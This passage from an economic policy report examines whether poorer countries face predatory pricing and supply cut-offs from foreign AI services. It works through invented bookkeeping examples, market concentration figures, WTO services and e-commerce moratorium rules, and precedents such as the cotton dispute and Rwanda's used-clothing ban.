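Hussain and Rizwan want Pakistan to go further, with its own cloud facilities, assembly of AI hardware and models for Urdu and regional languages. They would also require hospitals and farms to buy a fixed share of their AI from local firms. They worry about jobs and the import bill, but also about spying and foreign pressure. A country might reasonably pay something for security even if its AI firms never become competitive, but then Mill's test is irrelevant and the government should say how much the security is worth.

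Neither paper estimates what its proposals would cost buyers, so neither shows that they would pass Bastable's test. Both also put very different activities under one policy. Support for Urdu data sets fits the evidence on learning quite well, but assembling AI hardware in Pakistan looks more like Brazil in 1985. South Korea's drive gave its chosen industries cheap credit and low tariffs on their inputs, so it is a poor precedent for making foreign models expensive.

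China is a better precedent for Chan and colleagues than Korea. Its censors block many foreign websites, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so Chinese AI companies developed with little foreign competition for ordinary users at home. Some now sell abroad at lower prices than American rivals. They seem to pass Mill's test for an infant industry, at least while investors and richer parent companies cover some of their costs. But China has more than a billion potential customers and a huge supply of engineers. Its companies also built on American research and, for years, on American chips.

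Pakistan has had some success with a more open approach. Its IT service exports passed $1 billion in 2018 and reached $2.5 billion in 2022. Hussain and Rizwan credit active government support for most of this growth. They want similar support for AI services, which Pakistani firms already sell abroad using foreign cloud platforms and models. Limits on foreign suppliers would raise those exporters' costs first.

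## Dependence on foreign suppliers

Once local competitors have gone, a foreign supplier can raise its price or stop supplying. Having several rival suppliers is good protection against a price rise, but it may not protect at all against sanctions that bind all of them.

### How a predator gets its money back

The OECD's *Predatory Pricing* describes the practice as charging so little that competitors quit, which lets the predator raise prices in the long run. The strategy is profitable only if the later profits exceed the earlier losses, a recovery that competition lawyers call recoupment. Kaplow (2024) sets out the inference that a firm that did not expect to recover enough cannot have been engaged in predation. Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* decision of 1993, a predatory pricing claim under American law has required both a price below cost and a likelihood of recoupment. Hemphill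 and Weiser, in *Beyond Brooke Group*, object to the court's remarks that predation is implausible.

Suppose the foreign bookkeeping service in the second invented country charges each client $2 a month for two years, while its average total cost is $4. With 140,000 clients, it loses $280,000 a month, or $6.7 million over the two years. It then charges $6, and 120,000 firms still want the service. If it keeps all of them, it earns $240,000 a month above cost and recovers its losses in 28 months. If local bookkeepers come back as readily as they left, they win back a third of their old clients, and recovery takes 39 months. If another AI company sells the same service for $4, the supplier recovers nothing.

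Whether a supplier can recoup its losses by raising prices depends on having few rivals, clients who find it hard to leave, and competitors who are slow to return. It may also recoup them without raising prices, by selling advertising, learning from its users' conversations, or deterring start-ups in the next country.

The test is whether low prices were a sensible plan, but buyers can be harmed even when the seller had no such plan. A company may raise its price to $6 because its investors lost patience, without ever having thought about bookkeepers.

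### Who loses at $6

At $6, buyers are still $440,000 a month better off in total than when bookkeepers charged them $10. Bookkeepers lost $300,000 a month in surplus, so the country is $140,000 a month ahead. Even if no bookkeeper ever returned, the country would be worse off than it was without AI only if the price rose above about $7.20.

The $6 price hurts buyers only if local firms would by then have charged less. If local firms would have lowered their price to $5 after two years, buyers lose $122,500 a month. They saved $23 million during the two years at $2, so their losses take almost 16 years to equal those savings, ignoring interest. If local firms would have reached $1.50, buyers lose about $590,000 a month, and the losses equal the savings in a little over three years.

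The $1.50 case is the worrying one, but it is also the least likely to last. Firms that can use AI to bring their costs down to $1.50 have a strong incentive to enter the market when the foreign price reaches $6. The foreign supplier could keep them out only if they had to buy the model from it.

### How many rivals there are

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the index for AI models sold by the token fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two firms of equal size to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but American merger guidelines have classed any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023,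 and the four largest firms still had 81 per cent of sales.

Customers who can easily switch AI suppliers have done so on a large scale. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. The share of its traffic handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 per cent in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026, though their traffic grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so these figures probably overstate how readily an ordinary business would change suppliers.

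Prices at the cheap end look like those of a competitive market. OpenAI's small model Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens in June 2026, and its successor cost 10 cents and 50 cents in September. OpenAI attributed the largest cut to efficiency. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, attributes the cuts to cheap rivals such as DeepSeek and to how easily programmers can change models. Both explanations are probably right, since a firm with no rivals could have kept the savings. By November, small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had the same basic price (Willison, 2026). At that price, the shop's monthly accounts, which cost $1 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, would cost 5 cents, if such a small model could do them properly.

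Suppliers have more power over customers who want the best model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that total demand responds only weakly to price and that many users will pay more for quality.

### What it costs to leave

Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can switch suppliers by opening another app. Moving a long conversation costs more, because suppliers charge much less to reprocess text they have already stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment that sent a 100,000-token history to a DeepSeek model that had stored it and a Qwen model that had not. Qwen charged about 20 times as much per token as DeepSeek and split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. But the customer pays that premium only once, and 100,000 new tokens cost one cent at these small models' prices.

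Local application firms have more to lose, because they tune their instructions to one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites research finding that changes in wording that make no difference to a person can change which model does a task best, so a firm that switches models has to rewrite and retest its instructions. Taboga adds that the firm must also set up its links to other software and its access permissions again. Large savings can still justify switching. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

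The main obstacle to switching suppliers for the bookkeeping client is moving its ledgers. If that takes $48 of labor and the client expects to need the service for two more years, it will pay up to $2 a month more than a rival charges, so a supplier whose rival charges $4 could charge $6. This kind of lock-in may grow. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that services that remember their users become harder to leave even as tokens get cheaper.

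### Price rises so far

AI companies have raised prices several times in 2026, with mixed success. OpenAI doubled its price per token in April, when it replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) found that costs rose by 49 to 92 per cent for OpenRouter customers who moved to the new model. Five months later, OpenAI was selling a newer model in the same line for less than GPT-5.4 had cost.

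Chinese companies stopped offering unlimited use in the spring. ByteDance raised the price of a 15-second generated video from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan in under a month, according to Huxiu's *大模型集体涨价* (2026). Video takes a lot of computing, so the old price was probably far below cost. When ByteDance tried charging for its chatbot Doubao, users mocked it on social media. DeepSeek, meanwhile, made a 75 per cent price cut permanent.

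The free years in India have so far ended without a rise above the old price. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go in November were offered three months at 99 rupees each instead of 399. Kanchwala advised subscribers to tell OpenAI that the price was too high and that Gemini was the alternative. OpenAI would not need such an offer if it expected its customers to have nowhere else to go. In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend its advertising to Indian users of the free and Go plans, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

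### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

If a supplier raises its price, a new bookkeeping company can compete by downloading an open-weight model instead of training its own. Anyone may run such a model, so competition between hosts keeps the price near the cost of computing.

Suppose a firm in Kampala buys a computer with a good graphics card for $3,000 and uses it for three years, or $83 a month. Electricity costs $24 a month (500 watts, eight hours a day, 20 cents a kilowatt-hour) and a part-time technician costs $200. If the machine reads 1,000 tokens a second and writes 40, one shop's accounts take 25 minutes. It can serve 576 shops a month at 53 cents each, or 62 cents if the electricity has to come from a diesel generator at three times the price. With only 100 shops, the cost is about $3 each.

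Few firms would do this to save money while a foreign model does the job for 5 cents. But because the option exists, no foreign company could charge much more than 53 cents for the model's part of the work for long, so a bookkeeping service priced at $6 would attract local competitors.

The limit is looser for work that needs the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. A firm in Kampala would have to rent that capacity, probably abroad. Hosts also cannot always take on new customers. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. CSIS's *An Open Door* adds that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access.

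Developers may stop publishing open-weight models. Taboga notes that companies release them for strategic reasons, so they could change their minds. Firms could keep using the copies they already have, and a bookkeeper could paste new tax rules into the instructions. If the last published model can do a shop's accounts, it will permanently limit the price of that job. It would have less effect on the price of harder work, such as a full audit, as closed models improved. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have published open-weight models, as have Chinese companies, so new releases would end only if developers in several countries all stopped.

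### Losing access

A client who faces a $6 price can still buy the service, but a client whose supplier has gone may have no accounts at all. Suppose the $2 service disappears, no bookkeepers are left, and demand follows the same straight line up to $30. The country loses all $1.96 million of monthly consumer surplus, which leaves it $1.3 million a month worse off than if AI had never arrived. One month without the service wipes out two months of gains, so the country still comes out ahead if the service is missing less than about a third of the time. That threshold understates the risk for a hospital or a payroll office, where a week's interruption can do damage that the demand curve doesn't include.

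Companies have cut off customers for political reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service about a week later. In 2019 Adobe told Venezuelan customers that it would close their accounts to comply with an American order, but reversed the decision when the American government gave it a licence. Among AI developers, OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, wherever they were based.

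Access can also fail for more ordinary reasons. When an automated job stopped working, Willison found out that GitHub had closed a service offering many companies' models. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in about a dozen countries.

The best measurement of the effect of losing access comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass the block. ChatGPT was only four months old then, so a similar block might hurt more today.

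### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a list of 40 that also covers biotechnology and solar power. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas. They would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Licensing would be simplified for new open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

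The outright bans are narrower. They include models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft would not affect a shopkeeper in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek's app, or a firm that has already downloaded its models. But a Kenyan bank that wants a Chinese company to install a new model on the bank's own servers might have to wait for a licence. The draft would therefore hinder the arrangement that leaves the bank least dependent on its supplier, but not remote access, which a supplier can cut off almost immediately. Chinese officials have discussed limiting remote access too. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreigners' use of the most advanced models.

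The United States has also changed its policy on what foreigners may buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, and the Trump administration scrapped them in May, two days before they were due to take effect.

### The food price spike of 2007 and 2008

Food importers have already lived through a sudden loss of cheap supply. Thai rice cost less than $400 a tonne in January 2008 and around $900 in April. India, Vietnam and others restricted exports to keep rice cheap at home, which raised the world price, and importers such as the Philippines then raised it further by rushing to buy. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' trade measures caused about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices and almost 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices. Haiti, which by then bought most of its rice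 abroad, had riots in April, and its senate dismissed the prime minister.

Five countries sold about four-fifths of the world's rice exports, so the market was roughly as concentrated as the one for AI models. But exporting rice leaves less for people at home, which gives a government a strong reason to stop exports in a shortage. AI exports have the same problem when chips are scarce, but to a lesser degree. An open-weight model is also much easier to store than rice, which needs warehouses and spoils. A country can keep the model on a few disks, provided it also has machines to run it.

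### One supplier or many

A country that imports all its AI can still be fairly safe if its firms can choose among many suppliers. A country with its own AI industry can still depend on a single foreign company if all its local products run on that company's model. Exposure to price increases depends on how many companies compete to supply the country. Exposure to sanctions depends on how many governments could order a cut-off, so five American developers count as one. If the cables connecting the country to foreign data centres break, it loses every supplier hosted abroad at once, and only models running inside the country still work.

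A backup supplier can be inexpensive. A bookkeeping firm that uses an American model could test its instructions on a Chinese one every month, keep its clients' ledgers in a format that other software can read, and store a smaller open-weight model on a local machine. At 5 cents a shop, running all 576 shops' accounts through a second model would cost about $29 a month. Producing the whole service domestically would protect the firm from a cut-off only if the underlying chips and software came from a safer source than the model it replaced.

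## Tariffs, trade rules and retaliation

A government that wants to keep some local service firms in business, as a backup or to protect jobs, will probably consider a tariff first. For goods, WTO rules allow an anti-dumping duty against a low export price, a countervailing duty against a foreign subsidy, or a safeguard, which is a temporary barrier against a sudden surge in imports. None of these seems to cover AI services.

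### Why the usual remedies miss AI services

The $2 bookkeeping service in the second invented country has a dumping margin of 150 per cent, but the anti-dumping rules do not cover services.

The lack of anti-dumping rules for services matters less than it seems. WTO members have agreed to ceilings on most of their tariffs on goods, and anti-dumping rules let them exceed those ceilings when a foreign company sells too cheaply. GATS, the WTO agreement on services, has no tariff ceilings, so a country that has made no commitments on foreign bookkeeping can tax it without proving dumping. If the country has promised to treat foreign bookkeepers like its own, however, it has no dumping exception to use, however large the dumping margin.

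*AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (Chen, 2025) points out that the WTO's subsidy rules cover only physical products. In Article XV of GATS, members accepted that subsidies can distort trade in services and promised to negotiate rules, but they have never agreed on any. If a foreign government paid half of an AI company's bills and another country's bookkeepers lost their clients as a result, that country could request consultations, but the foreign government would only have to give the request "sympathetic consideration".

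Article X of GATS called for talks on a safeguard for services, which was supposed to take effect by 1998. Members extended the deadline several times and in 2004 stopped setting one. One obstacle is that few countries record how many services their residents buy from abroad, so it is hard to prove a surge in imports.

Chen proposes a special AI safeguard that would cover goods and services together and treat job losses alone as injury. It would favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Customs officials would struggle to tell the two apart, since the same program can double one bookkeeper's output and put another out of business. A test based on job losses alone would also allow protection even when buyers gain far more than workers lose.

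Lawyers have not settled whether generative AI is a good or a service, and according to *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, the answer decides which rules apply. If it were a good, a country could impose anti-dumping duties but would also have to respect its tariff ceilings. Many World Trade Organization members set that ceiling at zero for software on disks in the 1996 Information Technology Agreement.

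### How Brazil fought American cotton subsidies

Because cotton is a good, Brazil could use WTO rules against the American subsidies that West African farmers also blamed for low prices. It filed a complaint in 2002, arguing mainly that payments tied to low prices pushed the world price down further. A WTO panel largely agreed in 2004, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings in 2005. The judges also held that American loan guarantees for foreign buyers of cotton and other crops were illegal export subsidies.

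Congress repealed one programme in 2006 but kept most of the payments. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by up to $147.3 million a year for the effect on prices, plus an amount for the guarantees that depended on how much the United States used them. Brazil put the total for 2010 at $829 million. It published a list of about 100 American goods that would face higher tariffs and prepared to suspend some American patents and copyrights.

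Shortly before the tariffs were due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry, while continuing to subsidise its own farmers. It stopped paying in October 2013, and the two governments settled a year later. The United States paid a final $300 million and tightened the terms of its loan guarantees, and Brazil dropped the case. By then Brazil had received close to $800 million, and the dispute had lasted twelve years.

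Benin and Chad took part in the case as third parties and won no compensation. Brazil could threaten American carmakers and drug companies with real losses, but Benin buys too little from the United States to do so. A poor country would have the same difficulty in a dispute over AI, even if the rules covered services.

### What a country has promised under GATS

The GATS requires a country to treat suppliers from all WTO members equally in almost every service, a rule called most-favoured-nation treatment. A duty on American bookkeeping services alone would break this rule, whereas an anti-dumping duty on goods can single out one country's exporters.

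Two other obligations, market access and national treatment, apply only to the services each country lists in its schedule of commitments. If a country has promised market access for a service, it may not ban foreign suppliers or limit their number or sales. If it has promised national treatment, it may not treat them worse than local suppliers, including by taxing them more. A country makes these promises separately for each mode of supply, so it may let foreign accounting firms open branches but promise nothing about accounts prepared abroad.

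Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, notes that many developing countries have made few commitments on cross-border supply, the mode that matters most for AI. These countries could therefore be fairly free to impose duties on foreign AI services.

If a country has opened some services and not others, the legality of a duty depends on how the service is classified. Suppose a country has promised national treatment for computer services but nothing for accounting. A duty on the $2 service that spares local firms breaks the promise if the service is classified as a computer service, but is legal if it is classified as bookkeeping.

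Most countries based their schedules on a list of services that draws on a 1991 United Nations classification. *Data-driven platform as service* calls it out of date for digital services. Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, discuss a similar puzzle with "robot lawyers", programs that do legal work.

In 2007 the United States, the European Union and some other WTO members set out what they considered a computer service. They agreed that hosting a bank's website is a computer service, but the banking that customers do on it is still banking. By that reasoning, supplying a finished set of monthly accounts is bookkeeping, and selling access to a general model is a computer service. The service is harder to classify when a shopkeeper pastes receipts into a chatbot, because the supplier sells the same subscription for accounts, homework and recipes.

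Existing trade commitments can cover new technology. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings applied to music sold online. In 2005 it held that American bans on internet betting broke a US commitment on recreational services, because a ban is a quota of zero. Antigua, which brought the betting case, won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but was still waiting for a settlement more than a decade later.

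A country can withdraw a WTO commitment to open a service market if it compensates the members this harms, usually by opening other service markets. If it breaks the commitment instead and loses the resulting case, it can stall the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The Appellate Body has had no judges since 2020 because the United States blocked new appointments. For most countries, the practical risk is now that a trading partner will retaliate without WTO authorization.

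### The promise not to tax electronic transmissions

WTO members first promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions in May 1998. Jose describes this e-commerce moratorium as soft law. It stood outside the WTO's treaties, so no member could sue another for breaking it. Members had to renew it about every two years. It lapsed after the Seattle conference failed in 1999 and the Cancún conference failed in 2003, and members later revived it.

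Renewal became a bargaining chip as more trade moved online. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block it. Members renewed the promise in the last days of the conference but gave it an expiry date for the first time. In 2024 they extended it until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

Members never agreed on what an electronic transmission was, and they read the promise in three ways.

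| Reading | What the promise covered | Could a country have taxed a $2 online bookkeeping service? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, from countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa | The signal that carries the data, but not its content | Yes, because nearly all the value is in the content |
| Intermediate, mostly from trade scholars | Things that used to be physical goods, such as films, books and software | Yes, if its GATS promises allowed it |
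| Broad, from members such as Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom | The signal and everything sent through it | No |

Supporters of the broad reading argue that a promise covering only the signal would be almost worthless, since nobody pays much for the signal. Opponents fear that this reading opens services they deliberately left out of their GATS schedules. The European Union has long taken a third position, that electronic transmissions can be services and that customs duties do not apply to services.

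Indonesia is the only member known to have acted on the narrow reading. In 2018 it created a tariff heading, 99.01, for software and other digital goods that arrive electronically, and set the duty at zero. This gave Indonesia a legal basis for charging a duty later, and importers had to file declarations. In a July 2025 framework deal with the United States, Indonesia agreed to abolish these tariff lines and suspend the declaration requirement.

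### The lapse in Yaoundé

The United States went to the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 hoping to make the moratorium on e-commerce tariffs permanent. A later draft would have kept it until 30 June 2031, according to Bloomberg's *WTO Members Debate Five-Year Extension of E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it expire. By the end, the United States was offering an extension to 31 December 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years.

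In March 2026, WTO members let their 28-year-old promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions lapse because they could not agree on whether to extend it by two years or nearly five. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted an extension to 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. The conference closed in the early hours of 30 March, so the promise arguably ended a day before the commonly cited date of 31 March.

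Türkiye announced in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed a four-year one. Brazil seems to object to the length of the commitment. In August President Lula brought into force a digital trade agreement with Brazil's Mercosur partners (Macia 2026, *Lula promulga acordo digital com o Mercosul após barrar proposta dos EUA*).

### The agreements that replaced it

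Two groups of countries have tried to restore the promise among themselves. On 28 March in Yaoundé, the larger group adopted interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently bans duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. Its members aim to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026).

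Jose counts 67 members in this group, while the official release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), gives 66. The difference probably comes from how the European Union is counted. The WTO normally counts the EU's 27 member states plus the EU itself, which makes 28. In a 2016 dispute covered by IP-Watch's *WTO amendment on access to medicines faces EU conundrum* (2016), the European Commission counted only the member states, which would now give 27.

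The group wants the agreement to become part of the WTO's rules, but this requires the consent of every member, which it has not obtained. India and Pakistan object to the use of WTO staff and institutions for a deal the membership has not accepted. The United States, which has not joined, insists that the deal is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). China, which has joined, defended the arrangements in July.

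The smaller group formed around the United States. On 1 April, 23 members promised to keep transmissions duty-free until the WTO's General Council met in May, as VATupdate's *WTO members extend moratorium on digital customs duties until May* (2026) reported. When that meeting also failed, about 20 of them made a new promise that started on 8 May and had no end date. By the end of the month all 23 had signed it. They include Japan, Mexico, Malaysia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but no country in Africa or South Asia.

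Both promises use the broad reading, so they cover the accounts as well as the signal. They bind members only towards each other. Nigeria, for example, could put a duty on American AI services without breaking the pledge of the 23, because it did not join that pledge.

Nothing had replaced the moratorium for all WTO members by early December 2026. The General Council ended its October meeting without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that its head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members at the end of November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks. The next ministerial conference is in 2028.

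No WTO member had charged duties on e-commerce by mid-May, according to Omnitrans' *Nineteen WTO members reach deal not to impose duties on e-commerce* (2026). Jose did not expect countries to start soon, mainly because the duties would be hard to administer.

### Revenue and protection

Poorer countries rely more on customs duties than rich ones, and they lose some of that money when downloads replace disks and books. Outlook Business' *Streaming Netflix, downloading games may get costlier* cites estimates that the moratorium cost developing countries about $10 billion a year. Jose thinks that only a small part of the sum at stake is revenue governments used to collect, and that most is money they would like to collect from digital services that were never sold as physical goods.

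Opponents reply that governments can tax the same services with less distortion to the economy through a consumption tax that treats local and foreign suppliers alike. In some economic models, duties raise little revenue and harm buyers by more than they raise. These estimates depend on how many people would keep buying after the price rose. Supporters answer that many poor countries have weak tax systems and find customs duties easier to collect, which is true for goods arriving at a port but less obviously true for chatbot subscriptions.

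The case for protection is the infant-industry argument, which South Africa, among others, applies to digital firms. Rich countries can support their own firms with subsidies and government contracts, but a poor country short of public money can more easily afford a duty, because it raises revenue.

The United States argues that duties could protect local firms successfully only in the few countries with a large enough home market to support them. Duties would also make software and cloud computing more expensive for everyone else. A summary by the business group EACCNY cites an OECD analysis that found small firms and poorer economies would suffer most. For AI, the case against duties seems stronger, since they would also tax the many local start-ups that build on foreign models.

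### A duty on foreign bookkeeping

In the second invented country, 140,000 firms buy the foreign service at $2 a month, and no local bookkeeper will work for less than $4. If the supplier keeps its price at $2 after a duty is imposed, buyers pay the whole duty. The table shows the effect of each duty compared with free trade, in dollars a month.

| Duty per client | Buyers pay | Local clients | Buyers lose | Bookkeepers gain | Revenue | Country loses |
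|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4 | 0 | $270,000 | $0 | $260,000 | $10,000 |
| $3 | $5 | about 17,000 | $397,500 | $8,300 | $325,000 | $64,200 |
| $8 | $10 | 100,000 | $960,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $660,000 |

A duty that doubles the price to $4 does not save any local firm, but it works quite well as a tax because it raises $260,000 a month and costs the country only $10,000.

A duty of $3 lets bookkeepers keep about 17,000 of their 100,000 clients. The extra dollar of duty raises only $65,000 more in revenue and costs the country another $54,200. Those clients support about 830 bookkeepers at 20 clients each, so the country loses $77 a month for each bookkeeper. Each one collects $100 a month in fees, an average of $10 more than they could earn elsewhere.

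Only a duty of $8, or 400 per cent, would bring back all the old clients, and it would raise no money at all.

The country does better if the supplier absorbs part of the duty. Suppose the supplier responds to the $2 duty by cutting its price to $1.50, so that buyers pay $3.50. Buyers then lose about $204,000 a month, the government collects $265,000, and the country comes out about $61,000 ahead at the supplier's expense. A supplier whose marginal cost is $1 can afford this, but it might not bother for one small market, and a company that sells at one price worldwide probably would not.

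### How a government would collect the duty

Customs officers can't inspect an online service as they would a shipping container. Before they can charge a duty on it, officials have to decide what the import is, when it arrives, what it is worth and which country it comes from, and Jose finds little in existing customs practice to guide them. The data's route doesn't settle these questions, because data sent to a shop in Accra may pass through several countries. According to webhosting.today's *The WTO's 28-year ban on customs duties for digital transmissions lapsed* (2026), no law settles whether data relayed through a local server counts as an import.

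Taxing the payment is probably the practical course. The government could require the foreign supplier to register, count its local clients and send in $3 a month for each. Or it could order banks and mobile-money companies to collect the tax. When a client pays the supplier $2, the bank would take another $3 from the client and pass it to the treasury.

A bank can see that a customer paid OpenAI, but not whether the customer uses the service for bookkeeping or homework. A duty on AI bookkeeping alone would therefore depend on the supplier's own reports. The government could instead tax every AI subscription, but students, clinics and software firms would then pay the tax too.

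A duty of 150 per cent would add nothing to the price of a free chatbot. A shop that pays $2 a month for a specialised service might therefore switch to a free general one, which would leave the bookkeepers no better off and cost the treasury the duty. A fixed charge per user would cover free services too, but the supplier would have to count users who pay it nothing, and it might block the country instead.

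Other clients would pay with a relative's foreign bank card. A company with an office abroad could subscribe there and share the account.

The biggest gap in a tariff is for local firms that buy access to a foreign model and build the service themselves. In *Dependence on foreign suppliers*, the model's part of a shop's monthly accounts cost between 5 cents and $1. A 150 per cent duty on that would add at most $1.50. A local firm could pay the duty, add its own software and support, and might well sell the accounts for less than $5. If it downloaded an open-weight model, it would pay no duty at all.

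The duty would then move clients from a foreign AI service to local AI services, and few would go to people who keep accounts by hand. A government that wants local application firms might be satisfied with that. To get this result, it would have to set a lower duty on the model than on the finished service, as many countries set a lower duty on cloth than on shirts.

A service's origin matters once some countries trade duty-free with each other. Under the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, members have agreed not to charge duties on digital products that originate in other member countries. If an American company served Ghana from a data centre in Johannesburg, officials would have to decide whether the service was South African. An annex to the protocol sets rules for determining origin, and Jose suggests that such regional agreements could be a good place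 to learn how a duty might work.

Some trade lawyers doubt that a charge on subscriptions would be a customs duty. It would look much like an internal tax on digital services, and the United States has fought such taxes for years.

### American retaliation over digital taxes

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that it considers unfair to American business, and respond with tariffs. In 2019 France introduced a 3 per cent tax on the local revenue of large digital companies. The Trade Representative concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies such as Google and Amazon, and proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine and cheese.

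The United States then investigated ten other governments. In June 2021 it announced 25 per cent tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Officials set the tariffs to collect roughly as much as each country's tax took from American companies. They suspended the tariffs at once to allow time for talks, and dropped them after a deal on international tax reform.

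American tariff threats may have worked better than tariffs would have. India abolished one of its levies on foreign digital companies in 2024 and the other in 2025. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments fell due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Tax reform and domestic complaints, as well as American pressure, played a part in India's decisions.

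In July 2025 the United States opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments as well as ethanol and deforestation. The investigation was already open when Brazil blocked the moratorium's extension in Yaoundé eight months later.

The invented country exports $20 million of goods a month. Suppose half go to the United States, which responds to the $3 bookkeeping duty with a 10 per cent tariff. That tariff would come to $1 million a month if the goods kept selling. If exporters absorbed even a tenth of it, they would lose $100,000, twelve times what the duty earns the bookkeepers. American officials might instead match the size of the duty, as they did in 2021, and aim to collect $325,000 a month. Exporters would then lose as much as the bookkeepers gained if they absorbed less than 3 per cent of the tariff.

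### Digital clauses in recent trade deals

The United States has also asked for promises in advance. Jose cites an analysis of recent American tariff deals with nine trading partners by Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital regulation. The United States threatened higher tariffs on ordinary goods as it sought commitments on digital taxes, data flows and equal treatment of American digital products, but did not offer to open its own digital market further in return. In its October 2025 agreement, for example, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Several partners also promised never to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, broadly defined.

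These promises may be harder to escape than the old moratorium, which members could let lapse. Jose warns that some of the bilateral deals, like the pledge of the 23, lack the usual trade-agreement exceptions, such as those for protecting public morals or health. A government that later wanted to tax an AI service for such a reason might have no exception to rely on.

A government that promises the United States not to charge duties on AI has probably given up duties on all foreign AI. If AI is a service, the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS forbids that government from charging China's DeepSeek a duty that it does not charge OpenAI, unless its deal with the United States is broad enough to count as a regional trade agreement.

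A poor country might still judge the exchange worthwhile. If lower American tariffs save its garment factories, it has given up a tool that would have been hard to use and might have done little good. A large country such as Indonesia or Brazil gives up more by making the promise, because its home market might support local AI firms.

### The used-clothing ban and Rwanda

East African governments have already tried to keep out a nearly free import. In 2016 the leaders of the East African Community, which included Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, agreed to phase out imports of used clothing by 2019 so that local factories could recover. Rwanda went furthest, raising its duty from 20 cents to $2.50 a kilo, or from about 4 cents to about 50 cents on a light shirt.

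The Secondary Materials and Recycled Textiles Association, which represents American used-clothing dealers, asked the US government to act, claiming that the ban would cost 40,000 American jobs. The United States could apply pressure through the African Growth and Opportunity Act, a law that lets many African goods enter duty-free if their governments meet certain conditions, including progress towards removing barriers to American trade. Congress can withdraw these preferences, and a country that loses them has no WTO case because the United States never promised them.

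Kenya withdrew from the plan in 2017, and Tanzania and Uganda followed. Rwanda refused, and in July 2018 President Trump suspended duty-free treatment for its clothing exports.

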